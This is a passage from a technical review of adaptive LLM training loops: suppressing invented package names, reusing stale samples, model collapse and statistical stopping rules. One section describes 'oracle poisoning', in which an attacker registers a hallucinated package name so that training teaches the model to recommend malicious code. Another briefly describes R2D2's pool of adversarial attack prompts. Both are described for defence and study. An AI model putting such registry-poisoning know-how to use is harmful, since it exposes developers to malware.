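Training on the 20 original prompts without rewording them roughly halved the rate of invented packages, from 21.23% to 10.7%. The rate was 3.9% with six rewordings per prompt and 6.3% with ten. Coding scores were also higher with six rewordings than with none, rising from 65.9 to 70.2 on HumanEval and from 61.6 to 71.3 on MBPP. The worse result with ten rewordings came with a larger shift in how the model names packages, though its ordinary code changed very little.

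The paper again gives two rates for the condition without rewording, 12.7% in the description of the method and 10.7% in the ablation. Rewording helps considerably whichever figure is correct.

The best number of passes and rewordings is less certain. The main run used 20 inner passes and up to six rewordings and reached 2.56%. In the ablations, the run with 20 passes reached 5.7% and the run with six rewordings reached 3.9%. Either other settings differed or results vary by a few points between runs, and the results have no error ranges. The drop from 13.8% with one pass to 4.0% with 14 is probably too large to be noise. The rises from 4.0% to 5.7% and from 3.9% to 6.3% could be noise, so 14 passes and six rewordings are only starting points for developers.

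### Wrong labels and poisoned registries

Adaptive Unlearning needs a checker that can automatically determine whether an output is valid. Spracklen and colleagues expect it to work for other outputs that can be looked up or verified mechanically, such as literature references, API functions, or proofs in the formal language Lean, but they exclude open-ended factual claims. Their experiments cover one programming language and two models from the same family, and they lacked the computing power to train a frontier model this way.

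Even checking names against a package registry can mislabel real modules as invented. Standard-library modules such as os and json come with Python, so a list of PyPI packages may not contain them. According to *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, counting such modules as invented raised the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. The size of this error depends on how a program collects the names, since Churilov found no standard-library modules among the names he had counted as invented.

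Churilov did find two other kinds of error. Many packages have one name for installing and another for use in code. For example, programmers install opencv-python but write "import cv2". An earlier version of his study also relied on saved package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages. Of the 1,394 mentions by Claude Haiku 4.5 that he had originally counted as invented, 189 were correct import names and 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them.

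These errors inflate the measured rate in a survey, but they do more harm in a training loop, where the loss makes the model less likely to produce a correct name. Spracklen and colleagues note that their checker may also mislabel real packages from sources other than PyPI. A list of standard-library modules and a table of import names would remove many of the errors with little effort.

The opposite error is a security risk. If an attacker registers quickplot before the researchers save their copy of PyPI, the lookup accepts the name. Training then reinforces the tokens of quickplot instead of suppressing them, and the model learns to recommend the malicious package more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this *oracle poisoning*. Nothing in the loop would reveal it, because the measured hallucination rate would fall as if the training had worked. Their remedy is to check the saved list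 for malicious registrations before training.

Churilov provides the best estimate of how often this could happen. Of 2,282 names that his five models invented, 25 (1.1%) appeared in a registry within about six months. At least one of them carried malware, and at least one was an open reservation of the name. He did not inspect the contents of most of them. He had also accidentally published the 104 names that all five models invented, so he could test whether publicity attracts attackers. He saw no effect, but the groups were so small that he could have detected only a large increase. These rates reflect conditions in 2026 and could rise if attackers knew that a company was training a model on registry lookups.

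Older packages can cause the same problem. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. An old copy of the registry could still list some of these as valid. A newer copy would omit deleted packages but include any that attackers have registered since, so developers cannot solve the problem only by choosing a copy from the right date. They could also compare the list with public records of malicious packages, or avoid reinforcing names that are new and rarely downloaded.

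### Checking names at the time of use

The registry lookup used to label training data can also check a model's answer before a user sees it. The coding tool could then delete quickplot or ask the model to try again. *PackMonitor* intervenes earlier by monitoring the model as it writes, with the aim of preventing invented packages altogether.

Spracklen and colleagues reply that such a filter leaves the model's error rate unchanged. The filter has to run on every answer, needs access to a registry and adds a delay, and if it rejects an answer, the next attempt may contain another invented name. Training changes the model's weights, so the improvement remains wherever the model runs, including in tools without a filter.

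The argument about delay seems weak. PyPI has about 857,000 registered names, and a computer can search a local list of that size almost instantly. Asking the model for a new answer takes longer, but this is only necessary when the check finds an error. The stronger argument is that developers of models with public weights cannot make every user install a filter. But even after Adaptive Unlearning, at least 2.56% of the packages named in response to the test prompts did not exist, so a tool that installs packages automatically would still need the lookup.

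Methods that only guide the model towards real package names at the time of use are less dependable than a lookup that blocks invented ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven such methods on eight models with up to eight billion parameters. Adding information about real packages to the prompt reduced invented names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. Always choosing the most probable next token gave the best average balance between avoiding invented packages and recommending useful ones. When prompts contained made-up package names, hallucination rates rose by up to 45 percentage points. Adding package information and asking the model to revise its answer worked best on those prompts. Adaptive Unlearning has not been tested this way, since all its prompts were ordinary requests.

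Once an attacker has registered a name, a plain lookup has the same weakness as the training loop. As Spracklen and colleagues point out, the package passes the check, and the attacker can add convincing documentation to deceive a careful programmer. But a developer can correct the mistake faster with a lookup, because a filter can block a package as soon as somebody reports it, while a model that has learned to recommend the package will keep doing so until its developers retrain it.

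## How long should generated data be kept and reused?

Adaptive Unlearning trains on each batch of cached samples about 20 times, then discards it and generates a new one. Other developers could use a different number of passes, or keep old batches and mix them with new ones. More passes per batch reduce the compute spent on generation, but the samples become more out of date as the model changes. Whether old batches are kept matters more over many rounds, because a model repeatedly trained on its own outputs can accumulate errors and produce less varied text.

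### What reuse saves

Let G be the cost of generating and checking a batch, T the cost of one training pass over it, and K the number of passes before the loop generates the next batch. Each pass then costs

G/K + T.

If generation costs 10 units and a training pass costs 1, the formula gives these figures:

| Passes per batch | Cost per pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.5 |
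| 50 | 1.2 |

Reusing the data for ten passes instead of one saves 9 units per pass, but going from ten to twenty saves only another 0.5. The total can't fall below 1 unit per pass, because the model still has to train.

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* studies this trade-off in reinforcement learning. *Experience replay* means storing a model's outputs and training on them more than once. According to *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a summary of that work, generation can take more than 80% of the compute in this kind of training. At exactly 80%, generation uses four times as much compute as training. If one training pass takes 1 unit of compute, making ten passes over the same outputs would cut the total compute per pass, including generation, from 5 units to 1.4.

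A cheaper pass is not always better value, since another pass over the same samples usually teaches the model less than a pass over new ones. The theory in that work takes this into account. With T = 1, and if samples stay in storage for a fixed number of updates, the compute needed for a given amount of progress is proportional to

(1 + K/G)(1/K + c).

The constant c is larger when the store is small or its samples are strongly correlated. With G = 10 and an illustrative c = 0.1, the expression is 1.21 for one pass, 0.40 for ten and 0.45 for twenty. Each pass takes less compute with twenty passes than with ten, but the training as a whole takes about 12% more. The best number of passes is √(G/c), so generation that takes four times as much compute justifies only twice as many passes. In a loop like Adaptive Unlearning, extra passes also make the samples older, so the best number is probably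 lower than this formula gives.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, replay saved up to 40% of the generation compute without lowering accuracy. It also improved accuracy on a single attempt, but it improved the chance of getting at least one correct answer in several attempts by more, which suggests that the answers stayed varied. Larger savings may be possible, since Liang's *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* reports matching leading models of similar size with 30 to 450 times fewer generated answers. But other teams built those models, so differences besides reuse may explain part of the gap.

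### Too little reuse

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models train on new samples for a few updates and then discard them. Adaptive Unlearning performed poorly when it trained on each batch only once.

Spracklen and colleagues attribute the single-pass run's weaker result to the rapid replacement of samples, but the model may not have trained enough. One pass over 100 samples in groups of eight gives only 12 or 13 updates, so ten rounds would give about 125. Reinforcement learning runs often make thousands. If the single-pass run had the same number of rounds as the others, it had far fewer updates, and more rounds might have helped it as much as more passes. However, each extra round would have required generating new samples.

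### What staleness does

Suppose the model wrote all its cached samples when it was still inventing the name quickplot. After five passes over the cache, it has stopped inventing quickplot but started inventing easyplot. The cache contains no examples of easyplot, so further passes keep lowering the probability of a name the model no longer uses.

Most of the evidence on staleness comes from *asynchronous* reinforcement learning, in which some machines generate samples while others train the model. Neither group has to wait for the other, but the model trains on samples that an earlier version of it generated. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this approach with early work by Noukhovitch and colleagues, and identifies the main difficulties as keeping training stable and maintaining the learning signal.

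#### Age without repetition

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, separated the age of samples from their reuse. They generated answers in large blocks and trained on each answer once, so later answers in a block were stale but the model had not seen them before. Standard practice is to generate new answers about every four updates, and they tried every 1,024. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 4,096 updates, averaged over five mathematics tests:

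| Method | Updates between generations | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 4 | 47.3% | 23.7 hours |
| Standard GRPO | 1,024 | 41.8% | 17.9 hours |
| Modified GRPO | 1,024 | 48.0% | 18.1 hours |

Stale answers therefore hurt the standard method, but a modified version could still learn from them. GRPO computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it, and normally ignores updates that would push this ratio further outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. With very old answers, this rule discarded much of the useful signal. Allowing ratios up to 5 restored early progress, but training later collapsed.

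The collapse came from low-scoring answers, which training makes less likely. Once the model had made a token in such an answer about 10,000 times less likely, it would almost never reach the rest of the answer when generating text. Training on the rest damaged the model. The modified method skips these answers. The finding matters for any failure loop that lowers the probability of whole wrong answers. Adaptive Unlearning is less exposed because it suppresses only package names and its updates shrink as a name becomes rare.

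With the modified method and the same 4,096 updates, accuracy was 45.7% with one generation round, 46.1% with two, 48.0% with four and 47.3% with eight. An occasional refresh seems to be enough, though Tian and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions, and differences of one percentage point could be noise. The method worked less well on Qwen3-Base-8B, where it cut training time from 58.2 to 25.9 hours but accuracy fell from 50.3% to 48.2%.

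#### Staleness and the learning rate

Counting updates is not enough to measure staleness, because the learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes, meaning the points at which the generating machines receive the current weights. They trained two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Both models gave the same pattern:

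| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | Collapse at 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the learning rate multiplied by the refresh interval, so doubling the interval roughly halved the largest safe learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate, so a lower rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. With a refresh every 32 updates, runs at rates of 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁸ both looked safe at 200 updates, but the first collapsed after 320 while the second was still stable after about 1,400.

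Most of these configurations ran only once, and the exact threshold will differ for other models and losses, but the relationship is still a reason to interpret results on reuse carefully. With 20 passes over 100 samples in groups of eight, Adaptive Unlearning makes 250 updates before it samples again. If a developer raises the number of passes without changing the learning rate, a worse result may mean only that the learning rate is now too high.

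*Sampler Replay* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on samples up to 63 updates old. Training failed on both tasks without a correction for staleness. The paper tested two corrections that give less weight to updates from stale samples. Both worked on one task, but only one worked on the other. The paper notes that giving updates less weight also lowers the effective learning rate, which may partly explain why the corrections worked.

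#### A warning sign

A common correction multiplies each sample's contribution by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when generated. As the models drift apart, a few samples get enormous weights. The *effective sample size* measures this:

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each sample. If 100 samples have equal weights, the result is 100. If one has a weight of 100 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, it is about 4, so the batch is hardly more informative than four samples. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in this number reliably predicts unstable updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when the number falls, and training stayed stable with samples up to 128 updates old.

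#### Correct answers age better than mistakes

The effect of staleness also depends on what the training example contains. A correct solution to a mathematics problem stays correct however much the model changes, although the model may no longer need it. A wrong answer generated by the model reflects what an earlier version would have written, and the current version may no longer make the same mistake.

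Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncOPD*, found a related difference in *distillation*, where a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on text the student generated. They compared a teacher-weighted loss, which gives the most weight to tokens with high probability under the teacher, with a student-weighted loss, which does the same for tokens with high probability under the student. With new samples, the student-weighted loss gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen model higher accuracy. As the samples became older, accuracy with the student-weighted loss fell faster and eventually dropped below accuracy with the teacher-weighted loss. This is probably because the student's probabilities change during training, so stored teacher scores may not cover the tokens that have become likely. The penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts is also teacher-weighted,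 with a frozen copy of the model as the teacher.

### Mixing old samples with new ones

A *replay buffer* stores samples from several rounds, and each training batch mixes some of them with new ones. If a share s of every batch is new, each pass takes sG + T units. With the earlier values of G and T, that is 6 units when half of each batch is new and 2 when a tenth is new, the same as using every sample twice or ten times. But with a replay buffer, every batch includes samples generated by the current model.

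The simplest buffer discards the oldest samples first. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) uses this rule and fills the rest of each batch with recent answers from the buffer. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives every sample a priority that decays with age and removes the lowest-priority samples, so a useful sample can outlast a less useful one of the same age.

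Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, keep all new answers in the batch and add old ones from a buffer if their scores were far above or below their group's average. They drop answers from the buffer when they get too old. This method did better than both ordinary GRPO and a buffer without these rules on three sizes of Qwen3 model and five mathematics tests. The advantage over the plain buffer is evidence that the choice of old answers matters as well as the decision to keep them.

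*ExGRPO* (2025) tried several proportions and got its best results when half of the training data came from the buffer. It also retires problems that the model has solved. The retired set starts small and eventually grows as large as the buffer, so training moves towards the harder problems. A failure loop retires prompts for the same reason, but the model can start to fail on a retired prompt again after further training. The method in *Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is safer for difficult problems because it tests them again with the current model before choosing what to train on.

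In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models, together with R2D2, an adversarial training method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Finding an attack from scratch for every training step would be too slow, so R2D2 keeps a pool of attack prompts and reuses them. At each step it takes a few, adjusts them to work better against the current model, trains the model to refuse them and puts them back. It also replaces part of the pool from time to time. Updating the prompts as the model changes avoids much of the staleness of a fixed set.

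### Model collapse and the dispute over old data

In 2024, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described model collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The models became steadily worse. Rare content disappears first, because a limited sample may leave it out and the next model then never sees it. Errors also accumulate, because each model learns to reproduce the mistakes in its predecessor's text. Keeping a tenth of the original data in every round made the decline much smaller.

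Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the damage came from discarding old data. They analysed linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round replaces the data with the last model's outputs, the error after n rounds is n times the error of a model trained on real data. If each round adds to the existing data, the error is at most

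1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large. In round i, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its random errors move the fit by 1/i as much, and the squared error grows by 1/i². After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by about 1.55. The sum never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with small language models trained on children's stories pointed the same way.

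Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues objected in *Strong Model Collapse* that a bounded error can still be serious. They also studied regression, but with a fixed share of synthetic data. Even when that share was small, adding more data eventually stopped improving the model. The model kept improving only if the synthetic share shrank towards zero.

These results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether a model can become as good as one trained on real data alone. In the regression example, accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit but leaves it up to 65% higher than with real data alone. Accumulation is therefore safer than replacement.

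### What changes when a loop checks its outputs

None of these models had a checker. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) tests a loop with a weak one. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, writes its own exam questions and answers from topic names alone. It answers each question again without seeing its first answer, then answers a paraphrase, and the loop keeps the question only if all three answers agree. The loop also drops questions that the model already answers consistently. Each round uses new questions but starts from the previous round's weights.

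Accuracy on MMLU rose from 37.5% to 43.1% after three rounds and 47.7% after seven, then was 46.2% after both twelve and twenty. The loop replaced its data each round and did not collapse. However, the test only compares the probabilities of the given options, so it would not show a loss of variety in the model's writing. In a variant trained on three groups of topics, accuracy on a separate mathematics test fell by 4.9 points.

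Accuracy rose from 42.7% without the checks to 45.4% with the agreement check, and to 47.7% when the loop also dropped the easy questions. Consistent errors still pass the agreement check, and how much harm they do depends on how the loop uses the answers. Without filters, ordinary fine-tuning on the generated answers gave 38.8% accuracy, which fell to 33.1% when the researchers replaced three quarters of the answers with wrong ones. Sick and colleagues' own method gives the answer only to a teacher copy of the model, as a hint, and trains the student on the teacher's token probabilities. With the same replacement, its accuracy fell only from 42.7% to 40.8%.

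A reliable checker should stop errors it can recognise from accumulating. If the registry lookup rejects quickplot, the name cannot be treated as a correct answer in the next round. However, the lookup does not preserve variety. A model that recommends matplotlib for every charting task passes each time, even if it has forgotten several other good libraries. Partial Model Collapse uses this narrowing to remove unwanted answers, but the narrowing can also remove useful ones.

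The lookup also leaves the rest of each sample unchecked, although Adaptive Unlearning trains on that too. This part of the training resembles the replacement experiments, since each round uses only the latest outputs and no original data. Ten rounds may be too few to do serious damage, and the smaller model's coding scores held up. Spracklen and colleagues say that further training on synthetic data cannot restore lost variety, which is a good reason to keep the original data and an early copy of the weights.

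The argument for accumulating data applies to data that stays correct. Human-written examples and verified answers are worth keeping, and LLM2LLM generates new questions only from its original seed examples. The target model's old mistakes are less useful, and an old "I don't know" label may have become wrong. A sensible default is to store prompts and verified answers, but regenerate the model's own outputs when a prompt returns to training.

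Old data also takes time to train on. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) mixes general web text into fine-tuning to approximate the model's original training data, which developers seldom release. Adding one such example for every new one doubles the training compute. With ten passes per batch and the earlier figures, total compute per pass rises from 2 units to 3.

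### What to log and vary

The best settings depend on the model, the loss and the price of generation, so developers have to measure them in their own loop. A few records make this possible:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Time spent on generating, checking and training | Gives G and T, and shows when further reuse would save little |
| Age of each sample in updates, and the number of passes over it | Separates the effects of staleness and repetition |
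| Loss on cached samples, next to the failure rate of new outputs for the same prompts | Reveals memorisation if the loss falls but the failures continue |
| Effective sample size, or divergence from the model that wrote the batch | Warns of harmful staleness |
| Number of different correct answers per prompt | Reveals a loss of variety that the checker would miss |

Experiments should vary the number of passes and the learning rate together, for example by testing 1, 5, 10 and 20 passes at three learning rates each. It helps to compare the runs both at an equal number of updates, to see how reuse affects learning, and at equal total compute, to see whether reuse is worthwhile. The batch size is also worth testing. In Sick and colleagues' loop, going from 57 to 285 questions per round raised accuracy from 43.8% to 47.7%, but 570 questions gave 46.9%.

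A separate experiment should compare keeping old batches with replacing them, with the number of passes held fixed and enough rounds for a slow decline to appear. Each setting should run with several random seeds, because accuracy in Sick and colleagues' experiments varied by about 0.8 points between seeds, as much as the difference between 285 and 570 questions.

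## When should the search and the training stop?

Developers running an adaptive loop have to decide separately when to retire a prompt, when the current data are no longer useful and more are needed, when to end the search for failures, and when to end training. Evidence for one decision can be poor evidence for another. When a prompt stops causing failures, developers still know little about prompts nobody has tried. When a search finds no new kinds of failure, the old ones may still be uncorrected.

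The loops described so far use simple rules:

| Rule | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean set of samples | Adaptive Unlearning rewords a prompt when none of its five samples contains an invented package | Retire a prompt |
| Fixed number of rounds | Adaptive Unlearning also rewords a prompt after five outer rounds | Retire a prompt |
| Target score | SECA stops rewriting a question once the wrong option is probable enough | End the search on one question |
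| No gain for p steps | Forge writes new data after 15 steps without a better validation score | Add data |
| Compute budget | Adaptive Unlearning's runs had a limit of 24 or 12 hours | End training |

A fixed limit on rounds or hours makes the resources needed predictable, but it applies whether or not the model has improved. The other rules depend on results, so random variation in those results can trigger a stop too early or too late.

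### Retiring a prompt

Spracklen and colleagues draw five new samples for every active prompt in each outer round. Suppose that a prompt still leads the model to invent a package in 20% of samples. If the samples are independent, all five are clean with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The loop checks the prompt in up to five rounds, so even if training does not help at all, the chance that it passes at least once is

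1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)⁵ ≈ 86%.

The same calculation for other failure rates gives:

| True failure rate | Passes a single check | Passes at least once in five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 15% |
| 20% | 33% | 86% |
| 10% | 59% | 99% |
| 5% | 77% | Over 99% |

The rule can identify a prompt that fails half the time, but it can hardly distinguish a prompt that fails one time in ten from one that never fails.

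It is also possible to work backwards from a clean result. If the failure rate is f, the chance of n clean samples in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean samples in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A more general form of this test allows some failures. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses it to certify rules for cutting a model's reasoning short. The test computes the probability of k or fewer failures in n trials if the true failure rate were exactly at the permitted limit, and certifies the rule if that probability is small. To show that a failure rate is below 5%, a developer needs 59 samples if none fails and 93 if one does.

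All of these figures assume independent samples. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption and warns that correlation between repeated outputs would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. If the sampling settings make the model almost always pick the most probable token, five samples may be nearly identical and provide little more evidence than one.

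Retiring a prompt too early does limited damage in Adaptive Unlearning, because the model rewords the prompt and continues to train on the same task. Dropping a set with no invented names to suppress also saves compute. Retiring a prompt too early is more serious after the sixth and last rewording, when the task may leave the loop permanently. Exhausted prompts are also not evidence that the model no longer fails on them.

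A stricter rule need not require many samples for prompts that still fail often. The loop could sample each prompt until it produces either a failure or 59 samples in a row without one. At a failure rate of 20%, the first failure takes five samples on average, so only prompts that rarely fail require long tests. With 20 active prompts, one round would require at most 1,180 samples, compared with 100 under the existing rule.

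### Checking more than once

The 59-sample test has an error rate of about 5% if the loop runs it once. If the loop repeats the test after each of five rounds and retires a prompt the first time it passes, a prompt that still fails 5% of the time has about a 22% chance of passing at least once. The same problem arises when developers watch a failure rate during a test and stop as soon as it looks low enough.

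*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes a way for people who evaluate models on long benchmarks to stop at any time. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the evaluator chose the number of questions in advance. A *confidence sequence* provides an interval after every question, and with 95% probability all of those intervals contain the true value, so the evaluator can check the interval after each answer and still rely on it when they stop.

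One way to build such a test is as a betting game. To test the claim that a prompt fails at least 20% of the time, start with one unit of money. Multiply it by 1.2 after each clean sample and by 0.2 after each failure. At a failure rate of exactly 20%, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1,

so the money does not grow on average, and at higher failure rates it shrinks. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20, however often one looks. If it does reach 20, the developer can reject the claim and retire the prompt.

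The betting test reaches 20 units after 17 clean samples in a row. If one sample fails, it takes 26 clean ones. A fixed test of the same claim needs only 14 clean samples, but a single failure ends it, while the betting test lets the developer continue.

Training complicates this, because samples drawn before an update come from an older model. Combining them with later samples could show that the failure rate was below 20% at some point without showing that it is now. The safest approach is to start again from one unit after each update. With five rounds, raising the threshold from 20 units to 100 limits the chance of error to 1% per round and 5% overall.

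Several recent evaluations of language models use tests of this kind:

- *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) tests whether models that read images understand price charts. Companies charge for every query, and evaluators often stop early because of budgets or interim results, which invalidates a test designed for a fixed number of questions. The paper places its bets on independent groups of questions, because questions within a group are related. Rewordings of one seed prompt need the same treatment.
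- *CITE* (2026) applies sequential testing to self-consistency, a method that samples many answers to a question and relies on their agreement. In one setting, it reached a certification rate of at least 98% after about 12 samples on average. A method with a fixed sample size certified only 11%, even with 256 samples or more.
- *Cer-Eval* (2025) lets the user choose an acceptable error and confidence level, instead of always running the whole test set.
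- *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) deals with finding the best few models in a group and checking whether a model reaches a target.

These methods evaluate models whose weights stay fixed, so using them in a training loop requires the restarts described above. Choosing the most informative questions does not always help. Hsu and Shekhar compared several ways to select questions and found that picking at random sometimes did better than more adaptive methods.

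### Deciding when to add data

A *patience rule* ends a phase of work when the best score on a validation set has not improved for p steps. Developers often use it to end training, but in Forge it triggers the writing of new examples. Yuan and Qian set p to 15 on all eight benchmarks. In each step, Forge tries a revised prompt on a small batch of training examples, and scores it on the validation set only if it beats its predecessor on that batch. After 15 steps without a new best validation score, Forge makes 10 or 25 attempts to write new examples, depending on the benchmark, and then resumes the prompt search. It does this at most three or four times, for a maximum of 30 to 100 attempts.

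Yuan and Qian note that the score can plateau because the search has run out of useful revisions or because the training data no longer expose informative failures. One way to tell which is to add data. If the score starts rising again, the old data were probably the obstacle. If it doesn't, the new examples may have missed the model's weaknesses, or the program may be close to the best that revising prompts can achieve.

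A patience rule can trigger too early when the validation set is small. Forge's validation sets had between 45 and 150 examples. On the legal benchmark, which had 50, a single answer changes the score by two percentage points. A prompt that gets one or two answers right by luck can set a record that a slightly better prompt fails to beat. In Forge, triggering too early only means writing a few examples sooner than necessary. If the same rule ended training too early, the model would miss any improvement from further training, so deciding when to end training calls for more patience or a larger validation set.

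### Ending the search for failures

A search never runs out of prompts to try, so to decide when to stop, developers need to know how likely further tests are to reveal something new. Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers, which can generate altered inputs forever.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a solution from ecology. A biologist who catches insects in a rainforest never sees every species, but can use the rare species in the catch to estimate roughly how many remain unseen. In software testing, a "species" might be a path through the program or a type of crash, and in a failure loop it would be a type of failure.

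#### The Good–Turing estimate

Let n be the number of tests and f₁ the number of types that appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new type is

f₁ / n.

If 1,000 tests produced 40 types of failure that each appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next test will produce a new type is 40/1,000, or 4%. If we set aside one of the 1,000 tests at random, there is a 4% chance that it produced a type of failure missing from the other 999, because 40 of the tests produced a type that appeared only once. The next test is in nearly the same position relative to the first 1,000. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented this kind of estimate while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

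The estimate is much steadier than the time since the last discovery. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours, 447 of the paths had appeared only once in 63.6 million tests, which implied a new path about every minute and a half. AFL had found no new path for about 18 minutes by then, which might have suggested that the search was nearly finished. After 24 hours, the estimate implied a wait of about 15 minutes for the next path, although the latest was only 31 seconds old.

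Böhme also estimates the total number of types by adding roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. This estimate was less steady. His figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. The second estimate was too low, since the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. A tester who relied on it would have thought the search was closer to complete than it was.

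#### What counts as a new type

The estimate depends on how developers define a type of failure. If every invented package name is its own type, new types may keep appearing almost indefinitely. If all invented names for plotting libraries count as one type, the estimate falls much sooner. Developers should choose the definition before the search, because they can easily lower the estimate afterwards by merging types.

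The 4% does not measure the model's failure rate, so the search could be nearly complete while the model still fails often. For example, a model could write quickplot in half of its answers, but that name would stop counting as a type seen once after its second occurrence.

The number of failure types is also a poor guide. In Forge's runs, the program's score improved on both competition mathematics and tasks in simulated apps, but the number of failure modes recorded before each round of data generation rose from 5 in the first round to 12 in the last on the mathematics, and fell from 21 to 10 on the app tasks.

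The estimate can also go wrong when a single test reveals several types at once, as when one answer names eight packages that do not exist. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program where a rare input reaches a large new region of code. After 99 tests, four pieces of code have run exactly once, and the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth test runs about a thousand new pieces, and the estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the *tests* that contain at least one type seen only once. There are three, so the new estimate is 3/100.

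This correction can save a lot of testing time. In tests of the font library FreeType, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 10,000 after 93 minutes. A tester who waited for the Good–Turing estimate to reach that level would have stopped after 355 minutes. With the corrected estimate, they would have stopped after 92. Across eight programs, relying on the original estimate wasted about seven times as much testing time as relying on the corrected one.

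#### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next test comes from the same distribution as the previous ones. An adaptive search violates this assumption because it builds new tests from the prompts that caused failures. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 tests were variations on charting requests and the last 100 explored network protocols, which the search had only just reached. If 20 of the 40 types seen once came from those 100 tests, the chance of finding a new type in that area is closer to 20% than to the overall estimate of 4%.

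In Böhme's own data, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements ten minutes into the run. An extrapolation from the tests up to that point predicted 71.7% coverage after another five minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk in adaptive searches. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a run orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. The corrections for adaptive search are still crude. When Lee and Böhme tested three of them on eight programs, one gave estimates that were on average more than a thousand times too low, and the other two gave estimates 10 to 100 times too high.

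A training loop makes the problem worse, because the model and sometimes the proposer change along with the prompts. The developer can run a separate audit, freezing the model and generating perhaps 1,000 prompts from a fixed source without letting earlier results influence later prompts. The Good–Turing assumption then holds much better, although the estimate covers only the kinds of prompts that source produces. An audit will usually find fewer failures per test than the adaptive search, so it cannot replace the search as a source of training data.

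#### A weak search or a better model?

Another option is to stop when new failures take too many tests to find. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues describe a policy of ending a fuzzing run when it finds fewer than, for example, 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. A failure loop could set a similar threshold for the number of new failure types per 100 tests. This is a reasonable way to control spending, but a low rate does not show that the model is sound. The proposer may have started repeating itself, as one of ReverseGen's did, or the mutations may be staying too close to the seed prompts.

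Developers can separate these explanations by keeping a copy of the original model. Suppose that the search found 120 failures per 1,000 tests in the first round and 30 in the fifth. They can then run the fifth-round prompts on the original model:

- If the original model fails about 110 times, the search can still find failures, and the current model has probably improved on these prompts.
- If it fails only about 35 times, the search has probably become weaker.

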